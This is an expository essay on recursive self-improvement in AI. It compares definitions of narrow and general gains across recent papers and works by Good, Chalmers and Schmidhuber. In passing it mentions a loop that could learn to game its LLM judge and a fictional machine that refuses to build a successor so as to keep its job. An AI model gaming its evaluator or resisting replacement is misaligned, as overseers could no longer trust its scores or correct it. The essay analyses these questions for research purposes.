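# Narrow and general gains in recursive self-improvement

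## The parts of a self-improvement loop and the question of breadth

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements help it produce further improvements. The best-known version of the idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". One early attempt at RSI, the 1980s program EURISKO, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and weed out unproductive rules. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help, but nobody has made such proofs work for practical systems.

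Recent systems replace the proof with a test. A system changes some part of itself, runs the changed version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the result is good enough. Most of these loops improve only one thing, such as a coding score or the speed of a piece of low-level code. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for RSI or whether the system's general ability must also improve.

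The label "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) matters because people in 2026 use it as evidence that AI may have started to speed up its own development. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, traces the surge of interest in RSI to an Anthropic report that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code. OpenAI also claimed "early signs" of RSI in current systems, while sceptics replied that agents writing code under human direction are far from running the whole effort. Using the same label for a loop that raises one score and a process that speeds up AI development as a whole would obscure the difference between them.

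### What a loop consists of

Most current loops are built around a large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. A model on its own answers once and stops. To fix a bug in a large software project, it also needs instructions, a way to open files and run programs, some record of what it has tried, and code that calls it repeatedly until it finishes. Together, these make up the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. A model inside a scaffold is an agent.

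Ren and colleagues write an agent at step t as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold, Σ = (p, m, T, g), consists of prompts, memory, tools, and the remaining control logic, such as rules for scheduling work or safety limits. When a loop rewrites Σ but leaves θ unchanged, the model is called frozen.

The task agent does the scored work, and the improver proposes changes to the system. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the improver the meta agent in *Hyperagents* and define it as an agent whose only task is to modify existing agents and generate new ones. The two can be separate programs running on different models. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 propose rewrites of an agent that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, because testing each rewrite cost far more than proposing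 it and the cheaper model did the test tasks about as well. The task agent and improver can also be the same program in two roles, since an agent that writes code and is itself made of code can edit its own source files.

The evaluator assigns a quality signal to each candidate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists test suites, proof checkers, trained reward models, language models acting as judges, and human raters as examples. It includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning in a loop without something to measure it.

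The last part is the rule for keeping changes, which varies considerably between designs. Srikanth and colleagues keep a rewrite only if it scores higher than the best agent so far on data that the agent under test never sees. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-editing coding agent from 2025, keeps every new version that compiles and can still edit code, including versions that score worse than their parents, on the theory that a weak version may lead to a strong one later. In both systems, humans wrote the rule and the loop cannot change it.

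Hiding the grading data from an agent makes the score harder to exploit, but that data still determines which changes are kept. A change that is kept may therefore have scored well partly by chance. To learn whether it helps elsewhere, researchers need to test it on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that were not used to choose which changes to keep.

### One cycle, step by step

A cycle is one round of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a change that illustrates this clearly. The starting agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool handled only whole files, so to correct one line of a long file, the model had to reproduce the entire file and risked breaking other lines.

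The cycle starts when the software around the agents picks a parent from the versions kept so far, favoring high scorers with few descendants. A model reads the logs of that parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one feature to add, in this case finer control over viewing and editing. The parent receives the proposal as a problem statement, much like any other coding job, and implements it in its own source code using the clumsy editing tool it still has. The new agent's editing tool can display selected lines and replace a selected string of text.

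Next, the new agent attempts 10 tasks, mainly as a check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it goes on to a larger set. The evaluator counts the tasks solved. The new agent joins the collection, and if a later cycle picks it as a parent, it will rewrite its own code with the better tool.

That final step is the reason for calling such a loop recursive, because the tool for repairing other people's code is also the tool for the next self-edit. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a better editing tool makes a change easier to carry out but doesn't directly improve the choice of what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure governs that choice, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*, so the loop cannot change that part of the improver.

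Self-improvement loops vary widely in how much they can edit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) arranges existing work in a progression from fixed loops that evolve some product, to agents that modify themselves, to systems that also modify the process that generates their later changes.

### Changing the scaffold and changing the weights

In the example above, the cycle leaves the model unchanged. Other loops keep the scaffold fixed and retrain the model. The agent attempts tasks, its attempts produce a training signal (such as rewards or worked answers that passed a check), and a training procedure uses that signal to adjust the weights. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, a scaffold loop changes the scaffold Σ and keeps the weights θ fixed between steps, and a weight loop does the reverse.

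Scaffold changes are quick and easy to undo, and a person can read them because they consist of ordinary text and code. Retraining costs more, takes longer, and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while it learns new ones.

The more important difference for breadth is where a gain can show up. A model uses its weights for every task, so training on one kind of problem may help or harm its work on quite different ones. A new editing tool helps only an agent that has the tool and has files to edit. The underlying model also limits what a scaffold loop can achieve, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge about their system. These differences don't settle which kind of loop is more general, because a scaffold feature as simple as "try several times and pick the best attempt" could help with almost any task, and a round of training could teach a model only one narrow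 skill.

Some systems mix the two. In *RSIFlow* (2026), the task agent's weights, harness, and outputs such as code can all change, while the improver's weights stay fixed and only its harness evolves.

### What the loops try to improve

Two coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, come up repeatedly in this literature. One is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue, a bug report or request that someone filed on the code-hosting site GitHub and that a developer later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that what already worked still does. The agent gets credit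 only if every test passes.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, its engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or problem description in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. These make up 16 percent of the full set, and many of the faulty tests reject correct solutions. The second reason was leakage. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so for one problem from its identification number alone.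 The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Leakage probably distorts a comparison of two scaffolds around one frozen model less than it distorts a ranking of different models, because both runs use a model trained on the same fixes. The effect does not cancel out entirely, since a scaffold that allows more attempts gives the model more chances to reproduce a fix from its training data.

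Polyglot tests a wider range of programming languages. The makers of the coding assistant aider (2024) took 697 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from the teaching site Exercism, had seven models attempt them all, and kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved. Only 34 of those are in Python. The exercises mostly ask for a solution written from scratch in one file, whereas a SWE-bench problem may require edits across several. The standard score allows a second attempt after the model sees the test errors from its first, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count first attempts only, so their Polyglot figures aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

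A third common target is the GPU kernel. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used to train and run most large models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, by spreading the work over thousands of parallel threads. Two kernels can compute the same result at very different speeds, depending on how they divide the work and move data through the chip's memory. An evaluator can therefore check the output and time the run, which gives the loop a clear number to improve. The gain is very narrow because it applies to one operation, often on one type of chip.

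### Two invented loops

All of these measure performance on the scored work, and a loop can do well on them without getting better at improving itself. Suppose two loops each start from a coding agent that solves 20 percent of a benchmark, and each runs for four cycles.

In Loop A, the improver is a separate program that the loop cannot edit. It finds a change worth 5 points every cycle, and the agent ends at 40 percent. If the improver were given the original agent and the same budget again, it would again find a change worth 5 points.

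In Loop B the improver can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. Its changes add 0.2 points, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves the agent at 22 percent. However, given the original agent and the same budget as the first improver, the final improver finds a change worth 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for the first.

Loop A has doubled its score, which is a large task gain. It has no improver gain, meaning that its improver doesn't make better changes than before when given the same starting point and resources. Loop B has hardly any task gain, but its improver has become four times as productive. If both patterns continued, Loop A would reach 100 percent after 16 cycles and Loop B after 28, so someone who watched only the scores would never see Loop B ahead.

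Researchers have begun to measure the two quantities separately. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) distinguishes a version's current performance from the rate at which it produces stronger descendants, and warns that a version that scores well may have weak descendants. *Skill∞* (2026) grades an improver by how much it improves a skill, which is a reusable procedure for an agent. The improver gets a starting skill s₀, a set of tasks and a search budget, and returns an improved skill s₁. Its grade is the difference in task score, S(s₁) − S(s₀), averaged over many such assignments. Comparing the grades of an earlier and a later improver on identical assignments would distinguish Loop A from Loop B.

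*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) finds that only 4 of 26 studies claiming a better improver ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on a matched budget. Another 7 ran their loop once with an evolving improver and once with a frozen one. That shows whether letting the improver change helps, but not whether the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same starting point.

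Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about which of the two invented loops is recursive, because they define the term differently. If each accepted change only has to become part of the system that the next cycle edits, both loops qualify. If the improver itself has to get better, only Loop B qualifies. If broad ability has to rise, there is no reason yet to count either loop, because coding is the only ability anyone has measured in them.

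## What narrow and general can mean, and what definitions require

Loops A and B work only on coding, which makes them narrow in one sense. People also call a loop narrow for other reasons, and a gain can be narrow in one sense and broad in another.

### Four kinds of breadth

Task breadth is the range of tasks of one type that a gain covers. An agent that gets better at fixing bugs in one software project may not get better at fixing them in another. To measure task breadth, researchers need a rule for when two tasks are different. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose one for robots in *Who Improves the Robot?*, defining a task by the sequence of skills it requires. Grasping a cup from a table and grasping one from the top of a cabinet count as the same task. Fetching a cup from inside a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot must also open the door.

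When Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to the tests in seven robot studies, only two of the studies showed improvement across tasks. One of the others was Eureka, which writes reward code, the scoring rule that a robot learns from. Eureka's method is general and worked on 29 tasks, but each gain is narrow because Eureka wrote a separate reward for each task and the study tested the result on that same task.

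Domain breadth is the range of fields that a gain covers, such as coding, law and medicine. Srikanth and colleagues designed their loop for breadth by grading each candidate agent on three families of work: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for combinatorial puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. They expected a varied set to favor general mechanisms over tricks that suit one task. They later ran a test on weather forecasting, which is outside all three families.

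Portability is the range of models and programming languages with which a scaffold still helps. Improver breadth is the range of things an improver can improve. Some improvers can only write notes for an agent, while others edit the agent's code or the procedure that generates and accepts changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts components by their role, so a line of text in an agent's memory belongs to the improver if it governs future changes.

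A robotics experiment shows that task breadth and portability can differ widely in the same program. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model writes a program that makes a simulated two-armed robot do one job on a cluttered table. The model tests and repairs the program until it passes an exam, after which the program never changes. Each finished program, or skill, has almost no task breadth but is highly portable. On new table layouts, the three skills tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 trials with no language model running, and in 147 of 150 when a cheap model from another family called them.

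A gain can also be general across tasks but narrow across models. Suppose a loop adds an instruction that corrects one model's habit of skipping the last step of a long job. The instruction could help that model with law, coding and poetry but do nothing for a model without the habit.

### Three criteria for recursion

Under the retained-gain criterion, a loop is RSI if each accepted change becomes part of the system that the next cycle edits. The best reason for this criterion is that building on the last version can achieve more than starting again. Bai and colleagues tested this in eight controlled comparisons between a model's repair of its previous version of a skill and a new version it wrote from scratch. The repaired version did better on hidden layouts in all eight. A further control suggested that most of the advantage came from inheriting the previous version, and a little more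 from feedback on its failures. The repaired version did better in only five of the eight when compared with the best of several fresh attempts, which is a fairer test.

The improver criterion is stricter, since a loop qualifies only if it produces improver gains, even if only in a narrow domain. It requires these gains because a fixed improver limits what the loop can achieve, however many changes it accumulates. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* points out that a loop with a fixed improver can produce a better system, keep gaining over many rounds and do so reliably when rerun. Because none of these results requires recursion, the paper reserves "distinctively recursive" for the claim that the improver has become better.

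The general-gain criterion requires broad ability to rise. One argument for it is that improvement on a narrow task eventually stops, however good the improver is, because the agent has solved every problem in the benchmark or the kernel runs as fast as the chip allows. AI development also requires many abilities, including coding, choosing experiments and interpreting results, so a system that improved in only one would soon be held back by the others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that an "explosive" transition is more likely if systems can improve themselves "over an extended range of capabilities". But that claim is about how dramatic RSI could become, and a narrow loop could be recursive without being explosive.

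### Definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Srikanth and colleagues use the retained-gain criterion almost word for word. In their definition of RSI, "each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits". The rewritten agent need not propose any rewrites itself, and in their main run every rewrite came from a scaffold that human engineers had built over two years. They connect the two roles by arguing that the inner agent, which is the one being rewritten, edits code to raise a score, while the outer agent edits the inner agent's code to raise that agent's score. A better inner agent might therefore make a better outer one, but that needs a separate test, and theirs was inconclusive.

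Bai and colleagues also use the term in the permissive sense and state its limits: "The recursion is over the artifact, not over the author". The author is the language model that writes the skills, and its weights, prompts, tools and way of diagnosing failures stay the same. Five of their seven finished skills came from a first draft that already met the targets, which left little to improve through recursion.

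The criterion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* falls between the retained-gain and improver criteria. Its test is whether a kept change "changes how the next improvement is produced". Such a change may not make that improvement any better. Duan and colleagues, as reported in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), call recursion structural when an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective when the change also leads to better successors on a comparable budget, as judged by an independent assessment. The Darwin Gödel Machine is structurally recursive because each parent writes its child's code, but that alone doesn't make it effectively recursive.

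According to the paraphrase in *Harness^2* (2026), Duan and colleagues define RSI by persistent changes that "also affect how later improvements are generated, evaluated, and retained". They divide it into five levels. At the first three, a system carries out improvements, chooses strategies and acquires experience, and at the fifth it improves the improvement process itself. Bai and colleagues place their loop at the first three levels and make no claim to the fifth. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the levels measure autonomy, meaning who selects and carries out the changes. A system could therefore reach the top level while working in a single field.

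According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Ye and colleagues distinguish refinement of a single task, lasting self-improvement, and RSI, which also requires getting better at making further improvements. By that division, the main run of Srikanth and colleagues would count as lasting self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly uses "self-evolution" for changes that a system generates and keeps, and says that RSI "additionally involves revision of the improver". *Harness-S* (2026) applies a similar distinction to its own system, whose loop updates a model's weights and the choice of training experience but keeps the optimizer fixed. The paper contrasts this with "recursively redesigning the improvement algorithm".

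*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition, using the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. L is the robot's learned behavior, and J is its success rate on a protected test. If practice turns L into L′ and J(L′) > J(L), the behavior has improved. P is the learning procedure, which determines which attempts to collect, how to judge them and how to turn them into updates. To compare P with a revised procedure P′, researchers use each to train the same starting learner on the same budget. If the learner trained with P′ does better, written as J(P′) > J(P), the procedure has improved.

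Luo and colleagues don't count either result as recursive, because a human or a fixed search program could have made the revisions. They add an improver, I, which revises the procedure, and set two further tests:

- Let I₀ be the improver with its original knowledge and I₁ the same improver with what it has learned from earlier repairs. Given new failures F, I₁ must produce procedures that teach better, so J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F)).
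- I₁ must then help to improve itself. Let I₂ be the revision of I₁ that uses the acquired knowledge, and I₂* a revision of I₁ made with that knowledge withheld. I₂ must beat both I₁ and I₂*.

The second test rules out an improver that gets better only because an outside process keeps upgrading it. Luo and colleagues found no physical study that had isolated a gain of either kind. Their definition is strict about recursion but does not require breadth across domains, so a robot that only grasps objects could satisfy it.

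Zhou and colleagues build some breadth into the definition. Each updated improvement procedure must beat its predecessor from the same start and on the same budget, "with the gain measured across tasks", though those tasks could all be kitchen chores. On their scale from L0 to L5, a robot that revises its improvement procedure but gains on only one task reaches L2. They reserve L5 for RSI with independent evidence, and no study in their survey reaches it. They want an improver that can change partly because designers build an improvement procedure around particular tasks, and people usually have to rebuild it when new tasks arrive.

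Other definitions require a more capable successor. *From AGI to ASI* describes AI contributing to its own research and development, "thereby leading to improved AI systems" that speed up research further. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic uses "closing the loop" for the stage at which agents design and train their successors. These definitions come closest to the general-gain criterion, since the successor of a leading model is normally another general-purpose model. But neither definition requires every ability to improve, and a successor that was better only at AI research would fit the first.

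A few writers also require the standard of success to change, a condition that has little to do with breadth. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that modify "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", with no fixed outside standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Phil Schmid's website, argues that later rounds must face a harder test that the system still can't cheat, and concludes that current loops are not recursive. Asking whether the standard changes is useful for judging how far a loop can go, but it is a poor test of recursion, because the improver in Loop B gets better against a fixed score. If the test changed every round, researchers would also need a second, unchanging test to tell whether anything had improved.

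### Four hard cases

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and training adjusted the network toward what the search found. The stronger network then played the next round of games, but the learning algorithm stayed the same throughout.

The Go program meets the retained-gain criterion because each round of training starts from the network the last one produced. The improver criterion is harder to apply, but the program seems not to meet it. A strong network generates better training games than a weak one, so a new network would probably learn more from them on the same training budget. Luo and colleagues call this a "later-learning benefit" and distinguish it from an improvement in the learning procedure, because the way the games are produced and used stays the same. Zhou and colleagues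 likewise treat repeated fitting under a fixed procedure as part of running the existing mechanism. This view seems better than counting any source of better training data as an improver gain, since almost any model that learned from its own output would then qualify.

The Go program does what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called "weak RSI" in 2015, meaning improvement within a fixed algorithm. He expected its returns to diminish, and he reserved "strong RSI" for systems that improve their capacity to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his classification.

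An agent that improves at poetry separates the criteria in another way. Suppose a fixed improver keeps revising the agent's prompt and the poems get better. This meets only the retained-gain criterion. If the improver also learns which revisions tend to help, and finds better ones than it used to from the same original prompt, it meets the improver criterion, even though all the gains are in poetry. The ability that feeds back into the loop is skill at revising poetry prompts, and the quality of the poems is only how the loop measures that skill. Calling this loop recursive may sound absurd because better poems don't help anyone build better AI, but that affects how much the loop matters, not whether it is recursive.

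In practice, any of this would be hard to prove for the poetry loop. No test suite can check a poem, so a language model would probably do the grading. Chen and colleagues observe that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades where they aren't. A poetry loop might learn to get higher scores from its judge without writing better poems, and scoring new poems with a similar judge would not reveal this.

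In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a real example from legal work, where one language model has two roles. As a solver, it searches a large collection of documents and answers legal questions. As a learner, it reads the failed attempts, edits the solver's instructions and skills, and reruns the affected tasks and some that had already passed. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without causing new ones. Learners also store reflections on their own work, such as which strategies suited which failures, and later learners read them.

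Recursa therefore meets the retained-gain criterion, and its improver changes too, even though the model's weights and the harness code stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues write that each iteration changes how the model acts "as a solver as well as a learner". But the higher scores they report on held-out legal tasks measure the solver, not the learner. Testing the improver criterion requires comparing a learner that has the accumulated reflections with one that doesn't, with both starting from the same early version of the solver and working on the same budget.

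The last case concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the loop makes training examples by editing ECG traces, then measures each trace again to check the edit. It repairs the program that generates the examples when they contain errors, and it develops new ways of teaching the model in response to the model's own errors. It compares these teaching methods on a separate set of data. Over three rounds, the model's mean accuracy at answering questions about ECGs rose from 34.57 to 56.04 percent across the benchmarks. Its mean F1 score for classifying ECGs, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, rose from 24.27 to 34.03. The preferred teaching method also changed from direct reinforcement to contrasts that target what the model confuses.

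The evaluation covers seven benchmarks, so the gain has some breadth across tasks, but they all involve ECGs. The loop is more likely than the Go program to meet the improver criterion because it repairs the program that produces its training examples. The rise in accuracy doesn't show how much those repairs contributed, since the model also received three rounds of training. Running the first and last versions of that program on the original model would separate the two effects. Legal and ECG scores alone can't show that Recursa or ECG-RSI meets the general-gain criterion.

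### Whether the permissive use empties the term

If retaining gains is enough for RSI, the term is far too broad. Ordinary neural network training adjusts the weights left by the previous step, so nearly all machine learning would qualify. Requiring the system to propose its own changes would exclude ordinary training but still admit any agent that edits its own notes, tests them and keeps the useful ones. Chen and colleagues complain more broadly that the field's vocabulary "conflates fundamentally different ambitions".

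Many studies describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement (RSI) without claiming a better improver. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* counts 90 studies that use the label and 26 that make the claim, so at least 64 of the 90 don't make it.

One can reply that a permissive term does no harm if authors state its scope. Bai and colleagues state what changes, what stays fixed and which of Duan's levels they don't claim. In another survey, according to Zhou and colleagues, Wu and colleagues record separately what a system improves and how far the gain transfers, and they warn against combining independent properties into one scale. With that information, a reader can also spot what the audit calls a "scope gap", such as a claim about open-ended domains that rests only on coding benchmarks.

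Stating the scope works well for narrow domains. "Recursive self-improvement in reading ECGs" would be an exact claim if the generator had been shown to improve, and nobody would mistake it for a claim about general intelligence. Stating the scope works less well when the improver is fixed. The claim then means that the system improved repeatedly under an unchanging procedure, and "recursive" adds little to "repeatedly". People can also repeat the label without the scope stated in the paper.

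## Which capability must rise: general intelligence or the capacity to improve

A short argument favors the improver criterion over the general-gain criterion:

1. A process is recursive only if the output of one cycle raises what the next cycle can do.
2. What the next cycle can do depends only on the capacity to improve.
3. The capacity to improve must therefore rise, and general intelligence need not.

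### The premises in terms of S, I and g

Let S be the system that a loop works on, and let I be the improver. Let g(S, I) be the expected gain, the average rise in the score of S when I works on it for one cycle with a fixed budget. The gain is an average because an improver built on a language model may propose different changes on each run. If the loop turns its improver I₀ into I₁, the argument requires that g(S, I₁) > g(S, I₀).

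Both sides of this comparison use the same S because improving a system also changes how much there is left to gain. Suppose I₀ adds 6 points to the original system S₀, and I₁ then adds 5 points to the improved system S₁. The loop seems to be slowing down. But if I₁ would have added 8 points to S₀, the improver has become 2 points better, and the harder starting point has cost 3:

g(S₁, I₁) − g(S₀, I₀) = [g(S₀, I₁) − g(S₀, I₀)] + [g(S₁, I₁) − g(S₀, I₁)]

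−1 = 2 + (−3)

Premise 1 has two readings. If "what the next cycle can do" means the score it can reach, a fixed improver is enough, as the retained-gain criterion allows. If it means how much the next cycle can add from a given start, the improver has to get better. The argument doesn't settle which reading is right, so it can't refute the retained-gain criterion by itself. It does count against the general-gain criterion, because a coding loop's next cycle doesn't depend on whether the system has also improved at law and poetry on either reading.

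Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because whatever a cycle uses to find, make and check changes, such as skill at reading logs or a good editing tool, is part of the capacity to improve. Resources are the exception, since a cycle with twice the computing power can try more changes even if the improver is no better at choosing them. The fixed budget in g(S, I) excludes this case, but then it matters which unit the budget is measured in.

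In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recounts an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which AI systems design the processors they run on. Their speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and without physical limits, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This does not require the systems to become better designers. Each doubling increases how much they can improve in a year, but not how much they can improve in a trillion computing steps. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence.

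### Machine design as one activity among many

The argument for an intelligence explosion began with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is "one of these intellectual activities". This step requires only skill at design, so a machine that was unsurpassed at design but very poor at other activities, such as history, could also take it.

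This narrower version needs an extra assumption, that each new machine is better at design. If a machine designed brilliant chess-playing machines, the recursion would stop there, because chess players don't design anything. Good didn't need to state the assumption, since a machine that is better at everything is also a better designer. Assuming machines that were better at everything also supported his conclusion that they would leave human intelligence far behind. The recursion itself needs only better designers, and a loop could get those in other ways, such as by scoring each new machine on the machines it designs.

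In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had earlier started from a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one. That sounds more like a minimum level of design skill than superiority at everything. He still expected the result to be broad, with people handing over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes several ways it might fail. For example, more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

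### The capacity that feeds back and the capacities that follow

Chalmers restates the argument with two capacities to avoid relying on a single quantity called intelligence. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning roughly that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. The second, H, is a capacity that people care about and that will also increase if G increases enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

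The formal version gives each system a positive number for each capacity. G(x) measures how much of the capacity system x has, and G′(x) is the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying relative to a starting system x if it meets two conditions:

- G′(x) > G(x), so x can create a system with more of the capacity than x has.
- Among the systems that descend from x through ever-higher values of G, a rise in G brings at least a proportionate rise in G′. Whenever G(a) > G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

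Chalmers uses AI₀ for people, the starting system, and AI₁ for the first machine that surpasses them in G. Let δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). The second condition implies that each machine can create a successor with at least δ times its own G. If δ is 1.1, G rises by 10 percent per generation and reaches 100 times the human level in 49 generations.

Premise (i) of the restated argument is that G is self-amplifying relative to people. That alone is enough for an explosion in G, as long as the systems use their capacity and nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops them. Premise (ii) is that G "loosely tracks" H, meaning that for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If H rose 100-fold only after G had risen 1,000-fold, the explosion in H would take 73 generations instead of 49.

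Premise (ii) therefore extends the conclusion from one capacity to intelligence at large only if it holds for a wide range of capacities. Chalmers notes that most capacities people care about, such as the capacity to do science or bring about peace, are probably not self-amplifying and would explode only if they were correlated with one that is. He calls the extent of such correlations "a substantive open question" but suspects that there are enough of them to make an explosion interesting. Experiments on how training in one domain affects others give some evidence about these correlations in current models.

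G′ resembles g(S, I), but it measures the best system a creator can produce, whereas g measures the gain from a given start on a given budget. The condition for self-amplification is also stricter than the improver criterion. Chalmers considers a case of diminishing returns in which a 10 percent increase leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent. If the halving continued forever, the total rise would level off at about 21 percent. If these were gains in the capacity to improve, every improver would still be better than the last, so the loop would meet the improver criterion without causing an explosion.

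### Recursion toward a single goal

The Gödel machine shows how narrow the goal of a self-improving system can be. Its initial software contains a problem solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The goal takes the form of a utility function u, which assigns a number to the machine's expected future success. In the design of Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, the machine installs a rewrite only after proving a theorem with this meaning:

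u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program)

Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the proof also compares the rewrite with waiting for anything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine installs is "globally optimal" in this sense, provided the machine's axioms are consistent. The result holds for any utility function that someone can state formally.

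Two of Schmidhuber's examples have very narrow goals. In one, the machine gets a network of points and has a limited time to find a short round trip that visits them all. Its reward is 1 divided by the length of the best trip it finds. In the other, it has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1 divided by the time it takes.

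Suppose the Goldbach machine proves that it should replace part of its proof searcher with code that needs half as many steps. It can then find later rewrites with less computation, which is an improver gain, even though its only goal is to settle one question in number theory. Schmidhuber calls Gödel machines universal problem solvers in the sense that people can give them a wide range of goals, but any one machine keeps only the rewrites that serve its own goal. Since nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, the example shows that narrow recursion is coherent, but not that it would achieve much.

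A Gödel machine also has no reason to preserve its capacity to improve when its goal doesn't require that capacity. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. There, it may delete its proof searcher to save time. This rewrite improves its performance on the task but leaves it unable to improve further.

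### Excelling at everything except self-change

Now suppose a system surpasses people in law, medicine and physics, but no change it makes to its own code or weights improves it. When the system acts as its own improver, g(S, I) is zero. Engineers could raise its general ability for decades by retraining it every year, but this would not be recursive self-improvement (RSI), because the engineers would be making all the improvements.

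A rise in general ability is therefore not sufficient for recursion. But under the general-gain criterion it is only necessary, so someone who accepts that criterion can agree about this system. The Goldbach machine is a more direct counterexample because its improver gets better without anything else having to improve.

AIXI(t,l), a theoretical system designed by Marcus Hutter, comes close to the system in the thought experiment. It is a general method for earning reward in unknown environments. Before it acts, it examines every proof up to a chosen length, looking for proofs showing that a program never overestimates its own future reward. In each cycle it runs all the programs it found this way and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Each extra unit of proof length roughly doubles the work of the proof search. Schmidhuber points out that this search is hardwired,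 so AIXI(t,l) can never make it faster.

A system can also have the capacity to improve without using it. Good mentions a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers would count the refusal as a "motivational defeater", which keeps a system from exercising a capacity it has. Because recursion is something a process does, a system with a high g(S, I) that never works on itself isn't recursive either.

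### Improving only the improver

The opposite case is a system that improves only its own improver and produces nothing else. To tell whether it is getting better, someone would have to score the improver by g(S, I), the amount by which it raises the score of some system S. If S is also an improver, its score depends in turn on how much it raises the score of a third system. The chain has to end with a system scored on something other than improving, such as fixing bugs, because otherwise there is no basis for calling one improver better than another.

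"Better at improving" therefore needs a range of systems for which g(S, I) has to rise, which brings breadth back into the improver criterion. A single system is too small a range, because an improver could store a finished version of S₀ and return it whenever it receives S₀, which would give it a huge gain without any skill at improving. To rule this out, researchers have to test the improver on starting systems it hasn't seen before, though these could all come from one domain.

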